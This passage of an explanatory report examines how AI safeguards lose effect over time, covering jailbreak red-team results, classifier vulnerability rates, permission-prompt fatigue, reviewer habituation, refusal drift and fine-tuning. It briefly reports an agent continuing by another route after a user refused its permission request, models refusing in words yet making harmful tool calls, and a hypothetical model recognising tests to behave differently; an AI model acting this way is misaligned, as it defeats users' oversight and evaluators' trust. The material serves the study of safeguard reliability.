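*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Creo and colleagues measured the complexity of users' messages in 2.2 million conversations from six public data sets. They used a dozen measures, including length, range of vocabulary and how far the text could be compressed. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities that specialise in them. The attempts did not become more complex over time, while the models' replies became less toxic. Creo and colleagues argue that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated jailbreaks become, and they reject the idea of an endless arms race.

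The trend over time comes from one data set, WildChat, because the others lack dates or cover short periods. Toxic replies fell in a single step in June 2023. The change was −0.217 on a scale where 0 means no difference between two months and −1 means that every reply in the later month was less toxic than every reply in the earlier one. Other months differed by 0.052 or less, apart from a small rise in toxicity in the last month. Creo and colleagues attribute both the fall and the rise to updates of the underlying GPT models.

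Their definition of a jailbreak is also unusual. They count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's messages and the model's replies are automatically scored as toxic, whatever the user intended. This can include crude role-play and may miss polite requests for dangerous instructions.

These results are compatible with the decay that Piet and colleagues measured. A new jailbreak can be as simple as the old ones and still use wording that wasn't in a detector's training data, so stable complexity doesn't imply that a detector will keep working. The safeguards also differed in whether they were updated. Toxic replies in WildChat fell when OpenAI updated its models, while the fixed detector's misses rose.

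Red teams, the people employed to look for failures in a safeguard, provide more direct evidence of improvement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. The Institute's experts looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. On the earlier system they needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness, and their attack worked on 98% of requests. On the later one they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new attack, which worked on 89%.

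A comparison of two systems can't separate progress over time from differences between developers. For two other recent models from different providers, the AI Security Institute found a more than tenfold difference in the expert time needed for the same kind of request. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, also reports differences among four models given the same tests. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but breaking those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The choice of systems can therefore produce a large apparent trend.

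Progress has also been uneven across subjects. One model took five hours to break for biological misuse but 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the Institute, credits the gains to engineering effort. The experts eventually found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. The Institute adds that a model may not pose a risk just because it complies with a harmful request, since its answer could be wrong or useless to a novice.

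The 40-fold rise is a delay, so its benefit depends on how long attackers persist. As a rough illustration, if the average times to success are 10 minutes and seven hours, with a constant hazard per hour of expert work, attackers who give up after an hour would break the earlier system 99.8% of the time and the later one 13% of the time. The NNT for using the later safeguards instead of the earlier ones would then be 1.2 attackers. Attackers who keep going for 24 hours would break the later system 97% of the time, and the NNT would be 31.

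Red-team time also measures the work of finding an attack, which somebody has to do only once. The earlier system took 10 minutes because its weakness was already public. If the seven-hour attack on the later system became public, the next attacker might also need only minutes, until the developer fixed the weakness. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

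### New generations and ageing safeguards

A developer can therefore report stronger safeguards with every release even though each one weakens in use. Suppose a company launches a new detector every six months, and each misses half as many attacks at launch as the one before. Suppose also that each then weakens by about 0.59 percentage points a month, as the fixed detector did in the 2023 data.

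| Detector | Missed at launch | Missed after six months | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Second | 0.4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% |

The miss rate at launch falls by three quarters, but the average miss rate falls by less than a quarter. Retraining the third detector every month would lower its average to about 0.5%, if each update restored its launch performance. With drift this fast, updating a detector more often prevents far more harm than improving its launch performance.

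*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account from a developer of successive safeguards. It covers four versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Red teams had found attacks that the oldest version missed because it examined users' prompts and the model's answers separately. The newer versions judge each answer together with the prompt that produced it. In the paper, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

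| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

The production version's rate is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries. At the oldest version's rate, that many queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer versions together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the oldest version's rate, which is better evidence of progress. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the test questions and the red-teamers' rewards as testing went on. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack that got the two-stage cascade to answer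 all eight questions in detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also ran the production version on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. A classifier can directly prevent harm only in exchanges that it flags, so the NNT would be at least 2,000 queries even if every flagged query would have led to harm. Some flags were surely false alarms, so the true figure is higher. We can't tell from the flag rate how many attacks the classifier missed, or whether that number was growing.

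New models don't always start out with stronger safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the biosecurity organisation's tests of OpenAI's model before its November release. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused all along, so a test of the complete system would not have detected the weakness in one layer.

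Most public figures still describe a model around its release. Gray Swan, for example, publishes one report per model. It estimates the chance that a single attempt at biological misuse breaks the model's safeguards at 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. Both figures describe the safeguards in November 2026, so they don't show whether or how fast the safeguards weaken.

Repeated tests of the same models have only recently begun. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) gives results from 542 biology prompts that the organisation now runs regularly on models from ten developers. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most scores stayed flat; the exception was an Anthropic model whose share of harmless questions answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Because the prompts stay the same, such a change must come from the model, its safeguards or chance. The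 test is therefore well suited to catching unannounced updates, but flat scores can't rule out the kind of decay seen in the 2023 data, where the detector stayed the same and the attacks changed.

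## Changes in the people who use and supervise AI

A safeguard that depends on people can weaken even if the model, its filters and the attacks stay the same. Someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests may not read the next one. Through this habituation, people stop noticing a warning they have seen many times, so it prevents less harm and its NNT rises. People also come to rely on a system and check it less because they rarely find it wrong. This reliance raises the NNT of human review, but it can make an AI assistant's NNT look better because people get worse at working without the assistant. Learning lowers the NNT if experienced users step in at better moments, though it can raise the NNT of a tool whose help they no longer need.

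### Habituation to permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, its default settings made users approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

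Without a prompt, all of these commands would have gone ahead, so the absolute risk reduction is the share that testers blocked. The NNT rose from about 6 dangerous commands to 20 within one session. The residual risk rose by only a seventh, from 83% to 95%, because the safeguard was weak from the start.

Each prompt also interrupts the user, and nearly all prompts concern harmless commands. If one prompt in 10,000 concerned a dangerous command, users would have to answer about 59,000 prompts to prevent one early in a session, and 200,000 later on.

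The decline may not be entirely due to habituation. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked through quickly. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate in real use. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier decides which commands can run.

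The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands (an NNT of 1.1) and did equally well in short and long sessions. Testers blocked only 6 commands that the classifier would have allowed. Human review therefore has an NNT of about 7 dangerous commands on its own, but 176 when added to the classifier.

The figure of 176 is probably too pessimistic for a well-designed combination. The testers saw the dangerous command among many routine ones, and someone shown only the few commands that a classifier flagged as doubtful might read them more carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that more human involvement everywhere would only speed up complacency, and that people should be involved where they can exercise judgement competently.

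People who tire of a safeguard can also switch it off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. If dangerous commands were as common in those sessions as in the rest, and users in the rest refused 13.6% of them, the prompts would stop only 10.2% of dangerous commands overall, and the NNT would be 9.8 instead of 7.4. An evaluation that includes only people who still see the prompts would miss this loss.

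Refusing a permission request may not stop the agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one interviewee who refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If agents bypassed a third of refusals, the NNT would rise further, from 9.8 to about 15.

### Rising approval rates

Most companies don't plant dangerous commands to test their reviewers, so they can see only how often people approve, which is much harder to interpret. For example, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they don't approve everything.

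*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how approval changes over time among people who review code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of code from GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from another agent, Devin. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least 5 points, the rate rose for 65% and fell for 35%.

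The study considers two explanations, habituation and justified trust, and favours habituation because reviewers also put less effort into their comments. But reviewers would have less to comment on if the code had improved. The study adds that the practical outcome is the same either way, since more code passes with less scrutiny. However, the explanation matters a great deal for how much harm gets through.

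Suppose 10% of an agent's changes are faulty, and reviewers catch half of the faulty changes and never reject a good one. Later, the reviewers catch only 20% of the faulty changes. The agent may or may not have improved by then.

| Situation | Faulty changes | Share caught | Approval rate | NNT (reviews) | Faulty changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 50% | 95% | 20 | 5% of all changes |
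| Less careful reviewers, same agent | 10% | 20% | 98% | 50 | 8% |
| Less careful reviewers, better agent | 2% | 20% | 99.6% | 250 | 1.6% |

The approval rate and the NNT both rise in the two later situations, although the harm increases in one and falls by two thirds in the other. The NNT is highest where the least harm gets through, because a reviewer has little left to prevent. A rising NNT for human review therefore doesn't prove that reviewers have become careless. To find out, a company needs to know the share of faults they catch, which it can measure by planting known faults, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

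*Let the Agent Do It?* raises another possibility, that reviewers keep approving because they are under pressure to deliver. If so, a new reviewer with the same deadlines would do no better. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers so that no one person handles too many of an agent's changes. Rotation should help more if the cause is habit than if it is workload.

### Reliance and the comparison group

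People who oversee a system that is usually right tend to stop checking it properly. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey found this in experts as well as novices, and training did little to prevent it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that long use of AI agents can also erode the skills people need to take over when the agents fail. Showing people fewer prompts may reduce habituation, but it gives them less practice for the rare cases in which they need to step in.

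Evidence from medicine suggests that relying on AI can affect people's work even when it is switched off. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. After that, the tool was on for some days and off for others. The study measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It compared about three months before the tool's introduction with about three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while doctors got used to the tool.

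| Procedures | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The AI tool's NNT depends on which unassisted group it is compared with. After the tool was introduced, doctors found an adenoma in one more patient for every 34 procedures with the tool than without it. But they found an adenoma in one fewer patient for every 32 procedures with the tool than the same doctors had found unassisted before it was introduced. Neither difference is statistically significant. The fall in unassisted detection, from 28.4% to 22.4%, is significant, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

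A randomised trial may not detect this problem. If the doctors in both groups have come to rely on AI, the trial correctly measures the benefit of having it on that day, but it can't show whether introducing AI improved care. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this has inflated the results of earlier trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, an NNT of about 13. If reliance had lowered the unassisted rate by 6 points in those trials, the gain from introducing AI would be 2 points, and the NNT would be 50. Zhou objects that reliance is hard to support as an explanation without knowing whether the doctors working without AI in each trial had used it before.

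It's also uncertain whether reliance on AI caused the fall in Poland. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose their skill in three months. They may have changed their habits instead, which would probably be easier to reverse.

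The patients changed as well. The later group was slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, but included more men, which raises it. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the groups could have differed in other ways. The two centres that started with much higher detection rates than the others also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their earlier results were partly luck.

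Detection with AI was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. If doctors had lost skill only when working alone, and the tool helped as much as in other trials, detection with AI should have exceeded the original rate. Doctors may have searched less carefully because they expected the tool to find the polyps, but heavier workloads or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions in a random order. A comparison group of doctors who had never used the tool, followed over the same months, would also help to separate the effects of reliance and workload.

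### Learning when to step in

Experienced users of Claude Code let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users do, and they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the sessions of people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

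Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, a safeguard evaluation that counts only approvals would overstate any loss of oversight, because it would miss the interruptions that replaced those approvals.

The data don't show that experienced users choose better moments to interrupt, though. They interrupted more often, but Anthropic didn't measure how many harmful actions the interruptions stopped. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An NNT can't be calculated for beginners or experts without knowing the risk of harm both with and without interruptions.

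Beginners and experts may also be different kinds of people. To reach 750 sessions between late September and the study's publication in mid-February, someone would need to start about five a day. Such heavy users probably liked the product from the start, and people who distrusted it may have quit long before reaching that number. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action. Following the same people over time would control for differences between people, but not for changes in their tasks.

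Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These changes could reflect a better agent, more skilled users or both, and it's impossible to tell which from the number of interventions.

Learning can also reduce the benefit of a safeguard without anyone becoming careless. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested whether AI assistance helps human raters, whose judgements can serve as a check on AI systems. Between two waves of the study, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The form of assistance that had worked best earlier no longer improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

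Suppose, for illustration, that assistance always brings raters to 83% accuracy. It would then prevent one error for every 13 ratings in the first wave and one for every 333 in the later wave. The NNT would rise more than twentyfold even though assisted raters made as many errors as before. The comparison between waves doesn't prove that individual raters learned, because average accuracy could also rise if weaker raters left or stronger ones joined. Either way, an NNT from the first wave would greatly overstate how much the tool could help the later raters.

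### Training that people ignore or forget

Companies often respond to careless checking with more training. Phishing emails are a useful test of this approach because they arrive among many harmless messages, just as a dangerous command appears among many harmless ones. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a randomised experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US health system. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

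Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average, which is an NNT of about 59 emails. If that gap held for the seven emails after the first, training would prevent one click for about every eight employees over the experiment. But a real attacker may need only one person to click. At click rates of 8% to 10%, at least one person in an office of 100 would almost certainly click, even with training.

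The type of email mattered much more than the training. The share of recipients fooled was 1.8% for an email about a password reset and 30.8% for one about a new vacation policy. The NNT, averaged over the four training groups, was 33 for an email about building evacuations and about 370 for the vacation email. For the password email, trained employees clicked slightly more often than the control group. A company that sent the password email in January and the vacation email in August, with no control group, would conclude that its staff had become 17 times as likely to be fooled.

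Earlier studies had found that people's scores on security quizzes return to their old level within one to five months of training. Ho and colleagues therefore checked whether employees who had recently taken the company's separate annual course clicked less often than those who had taken it long ago. They found no significant relationship. The course's protection may have lasted all year, or the course may never have protected anyone. They couldn't tell which, because every employee had to take the course and there was no untrained group for comparison.

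Employees showed no sign of training fatigue either. They completed 23% of their first training sessions and 24% of later ones. Most had ignored the material from the beginning, and over half of all sessions ended within 10 seconds.

Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one and didn't finish. But they chose whether to finish, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the training itself probably helped, because employees who completed a static page did no better than those who didn't. This is suggestive but not decisive, because finishing an interactive session required answering every question, while finishing a static page only required clicking a button. Finishing the interactive session may therefore be a stronger sign of diligence.

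Fading is clearer in experiments that measure the same kind of protection on several dates. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants in total. In the first, people read a message warning them about false claims that scientists disagree on human-caused climate change. They then saw such a claim either immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later, and estimated how many scientists agree.

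The warning raised these estimates above the control group's by 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of an online game that teaches common manipulation techniques faded faster, from 0.78 immediately to 0.24 after 9 days, when it was no longer statistically significant. These effects are differences on a scale, not probabilities of an event, so converting them to an NNT requires choosing a cut-off for who counts as misled.

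Among people who read the climate warning again after 8 days, its effect at day 29 was 0.48 standard deviations. The reminder improved their memory of the message but not their motivation to resist misinformation, which suggests that the protection fades mainly because people forget. But the value of a reminder, like that of a second vaccine dose, depends on how much it adds to the first. People who had the reminder did better than those who had only the first warning by 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

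The climate results also show the danger of estimating a half-life from early data. At first, the effect halved in about eight and a half days. If it had kept fading at that rate, only 0.07 standard deviations would have remained after 29 days, a quarter of what Maertens and colleagues found. Their estimate for day 29 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.47, but even the lower end exceeds the prediction. Extrapolating from two measurements in the first week or so would have made the warning seem almost useless after a month.

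## Changes in the model and in the underlying risk

An NNT compares the risk of harm with a safeguard to the risk without it. Tired reviewers and forgotten training raise the risk with the safeguard, but the risk without it, called the baseline risk, also changes. A more capable model can give more dangerous help, an agent with tools can carry out a request that a chatbot could only answer, and more people may try to misuse either one. Each of these changes raises the baseline risk, which lowers the NNT.

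### When the danger grows

Suppose a safeguard prevents 90% of harmful events throughout the year, and the baseline risk is 0.001 events per user per month. Over 12 months, the baseline risk adds up to 0.012 events per user. The safeguard prevents 0.0108 events per user, so the NNT is about 93, and the residual risk is 0.0012 events per user.

If the baseline instead doubles every six months, the total for the year is

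∫₀¹² 0.001 × 2^(t/6) dt = 0.001 × (6 / ln 2) × (2² − 1) = 0.026.

The safeguard now prevents 0.0234 events per user, so the NNT is about 43. The residual risk is 0.0026. The NNT has more than halved because the underlying risk grew, and more than twice as many users come to harm.

A safeguard can also fade while the baseline risk changes, as happened with the RSV vaccine. In the table below, the fading safeguard again starts at 90% and has a half-life of six months.

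| Baseline risk | Safeguard | NNT for 12 months | Events per 10,000 users without it | Events per 10,000 users with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Constant | 93 | 120 | 12 |
| Doubles every six months | Constant | 43 | 260 | 26 |
| Doubles every six months | Fading | 93 | 260 | 152 |
| Steady | Fading | 171 | 120 | 62 |
| Halves every six months | Constant | 171 | 65 | 6 |

An NNT of 93 could mean that the safeguard's effectiveness and the underlying risk are both constant, or that the safeguard is weakening while the risk rises. In the second case, the doubling of the risk exactly offsets the weakening, so the safeguard prevents the same number of events every month while the residual harm rises to almost 13 times its initial level. The NNT of 171 is equally ambiguous, since either a weaker safeguard or a lower underlying risk could produce it.

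Any two of baseline risk, residual risk and NNT determine the third, but the NNT alone doesn't determine either of the others, so the three have to be read together. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) similarly argues that journals should require heart and kidney trials to report baseline event rates, absolute risk reductions and NNTs alongside relative effects, and to state the time horizon.

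Some medical papers state their assumptions about baseline risk. *SARS-CoV-2 vaccination modelling for safe surgery to save lives* estimated that vaccinating 1,840 people aged 70 or over would prevent one COVID-19 death in a year, with a best case of 1,196 and a worst case of 3,066. The estimate assumes that infections continue at the same rate all year. If infections had doubled every six months, the number needed to vaccinate would have been about 850, which is below the best case. If they had halved every six months, it would have been about 3,400, which is above the worst case.

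The effect of extra danger on the NNT also depends on whether it comes from new users or heavier use. If a service grows from one million users to ten million with the same risk per user, the NNT in the steady example stays at 93, but the residual harm rises from 1,200 events a year to 12,000. If existing users send more requests instead, the baseline risk per user rises while the NNT per request stays the same. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, mentions a 10- to 100-fold increase in the volume of text that coding models process, but doesn't separate new users from heavier use.

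Zaitoon and colleagues suggest estimating a patient's benefit by applying the relative effect to that patient's own baseline risk. This works if the relative effect is about the same at every level of risk, which is doubtful when more determined people cause the added risk. Suppose the baseline doubles from 1 to 2 events per 1,000 users a month because persistent users arrive who make ten attempts each. A safeguard that blocks 90% of attempts prevents only about 35% of the events these users would cause. The residual risk rises from 0.1 to 0.75 per 1,000, even though the NNT improves from 1,111 to 800. Applying the original 90% reduction to everyone would have predicted a residual risk of only 0.2 per 1,000.

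### New models and new tools

Replacing the model changes the risk both with and without the safeguard. Suppose an upgrade raises the baseline risk from 0.001 to 0.003 a month, and the safeguard, which engineers tuned for the old model, now prevents 80% of events instead of 90%. The residual risk rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006, and the NNT falls from 1,111 to 417. A developer who measured the new residual risk but kept the old baseline would calculate an NNT of 2,500 and wrongly conclude that the safeguard had lost more than half its effect.

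In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) measured how residual risk changes between model releases. They gave four models, and later their successors, the same 726 adversarial prompts, written by 26 professional red-teamers. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. Human raters judged how harmful each answer was. The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

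| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With an image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19%, 27% | 30%, 26% | 9%, 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9%, 19% | 12%, 20% | 5%, 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62%, 55% | 63%, 60% | 61%, 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 39%, 34% | 31%, 33% | 47%, 35% |

The newer Claude model allowed one more successful attack than the older one for every 10 adversarial prompts, while the newer Pixtral model allowed one fewer than its predecessor for every 14. A text-only test would have shown the wrong direction of change for two of the four families, with GPT appearing to improve and Qwen appearing to get worse.

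The sizes of these changes are uncertain. The rates above come from the paper's appendix, but in one place its main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. Those lower rates would make both increases larger and turn GPT's text-only improvement into a decline. Different people also rated the two generations. If the second group was stricter, that could explain part of the increases for GPT and Claude, but not the decreases for Pixtral and Qwen. All eight models are now old, so the results are better evidence that safety can move in either direction than of how safe current products are.

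GPT-4's refusal rate in real chat logs rose and then fell within a year. *RAW* (2026) compares versions of the model on the riskiest tenth of prompts in its data. The March 2023 version refused 11% of them, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%, and the January 2024 version refused 26%. If each refusal prevented one harmful answer, the NNT fell from 9 prompts to 2.4, then rose to 3.8. Each version had different users, so differences in their prompts may explain some of the change.

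A particular refusal can disappear. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a model refused in all 15 runs to give a reliability score to a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. The same version gave the claim a score of 25 every time when accessed through the developer API. Refusals like this appeared in two model families and faded from both within one version cycle.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) is more reassuring. On a set of prompts about demographic groups, unsafe output stayed below 0.12% from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, while the refusal rate rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. The study concludes that one snapshot of a model represents its family reasonably well, because models differ more between families than between generations of the same family. Ford and colleagues' data partly agree, since Claude had the lowest attack success rate in both rounds and Pixtral the highest.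 But Claude's rate roughly doubled, although its rank stayed the same. A snapshot may therefore be good enough for choosing between families but too old for calculating residual risk.

Giving a model tools can weaken a safeguard even if the model stays the same. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts, in ordinary chat and with tools available. Models sometimes refused a request in words but made the harmful tool call anyway. In the worst cases, a model made the harmful call on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. If refusals prevented 90% of harm in chat and two thirds of them failed once the model had tools, the safeguard would then prevent only about 30% of harm. The baseline risk would probably rise too, because the model could do damage without a person to carry out the harmful action.

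The cause seems to be partly internal to the models. In four of the five, the signal associated with refusing in chat was weaker when the model was choosing an action. But even with the signal restored, most unsafe calls remained in four of the five models, so strengthening it would probably not be enough as a safeguard.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Many companies fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, which can weaken its refusals even when the examples are harmless. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant built by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 87.0% to 57.5%. Its score on medical exam questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a clinic that checked only medical quality would have noticed little change.

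Assuming that a model with no safety training would answer every HarmBench request, the NNT of refusals rose from 1.15 requests to 1.74. The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse more than tripled, from 13% to 42.5%. One repair method, which adjusts the weights directly, brought refusals back up to 72.0%, but in a separate run at full strength it cut refusals to 13.5% and reduced medical accuracy to 20.7%.

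Results for other medical models are mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from, using conversations in Japanese. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, tested 14 medical models as controllers of a simulated hospital robot and found no significant overall safety benefit over their general-purpose counterparts. An average change near zero can hide large changes in individual models, so a company needs to know the result for the model it deploys.

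Researchers at Canada's National Research Council studied how far such measurements can be trusted (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). They fine-tuned two small models on two general-purpose data sets and tested 150 checkpoints, or saved versions. Both models fulfilled more unsafe requests after fine-tuning on either data set, but the size of the increase depended heavily on chance. With the same data and settings, one model fulfilled 73% or 82% of unsafe requests depending only on the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Compared with a model that fulfils every request, its refusals had an NNT of 3.7 or 5.6 requests, respectively.

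A later study by the same group, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), found a less uniform effect when it trained four models on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Safety usually got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered. The two larger models ended about as safe as they started, and one smaller model improved. Llama 3.2 1B became more harmful in both studies.

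Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that an automatic judge can label useless answers as unsafe. After training on multiple-choice questions, a Qwen model sometimes answered harmful requests with a single letter, which helps no one. The judge marked many of these answers as unsafe, so the measured residual risk was too high.

### Models that learn in use

Fine-tuning produces a new version that somebody can test before releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that keep changing after release. Usually, a developer trains a model, freezes its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), evaluates it and then deploys it, so the test results describe the model that people use. If the weights keep changing in response to users, the results describe a model that no longer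 exists, and the evaluation has what the article calls a "half-life".

The article's example is a hypothetical coding assistant that learns for six months. It may learn about software attacks from security researchers, which raises the baseline risk. It may also refuse less, because users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and this lowers the fraction of events prevented. Together these changes could leave the NNT flat while residual harm grows, as happened when a safeguard weakened while the risk doubled. The assistant may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them, so that the measured effect no longer matches the real one.

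The article treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the next update. This overstates how long the evaluation stays valid, because a frozen jailbreak detector let through 27 times as many attempts after nine months of new attacks. *Position* (2026), by contrast, argues that fixed systems either degrade or need people to intervene as their environment changes, so learning after deployment may be necessary for safety. Both can be right, since freezing a model removes one source of change but leaves it exposed to the others.

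Most current products learn far less than the imagined assistant. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, which also stops users from retraining it through their feedback. Products do adapt, but through memory. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a process called "dreaming", in which ChatGPT gathers memories from past chats in the background. Anthropic (2026) uses the same name for a process that checks and enriches the memory of its Claude Managed Agents between sessions. Stored text is easier to inspect and delete than a change in the weights, but it still affects later answers, and a test that starts every conversation with an empty memory will miss this.

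Composer, the model in the coding tool Cursor, comes much closer to continuous learning. Jackson and colleagues, who worked on it, describe collecting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions, turning users' responses into a training signal and updating all the model's weights. They could release a new version as often as every five hours. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably some way off. But Composer shows that frequent updates from live use are already practical for a commercial model, although each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it.

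### Can each update be evaluated again?

Developers could respond to these changes by testing every new version. Cursor ran automatic tests on each Composer update and released it only if there were no significant regressions. Jackson and colleagues don't mention separate safety tests, but a developer could add them. As long as updates arrive as distinct versions, a developer could in principle evaluate each one.

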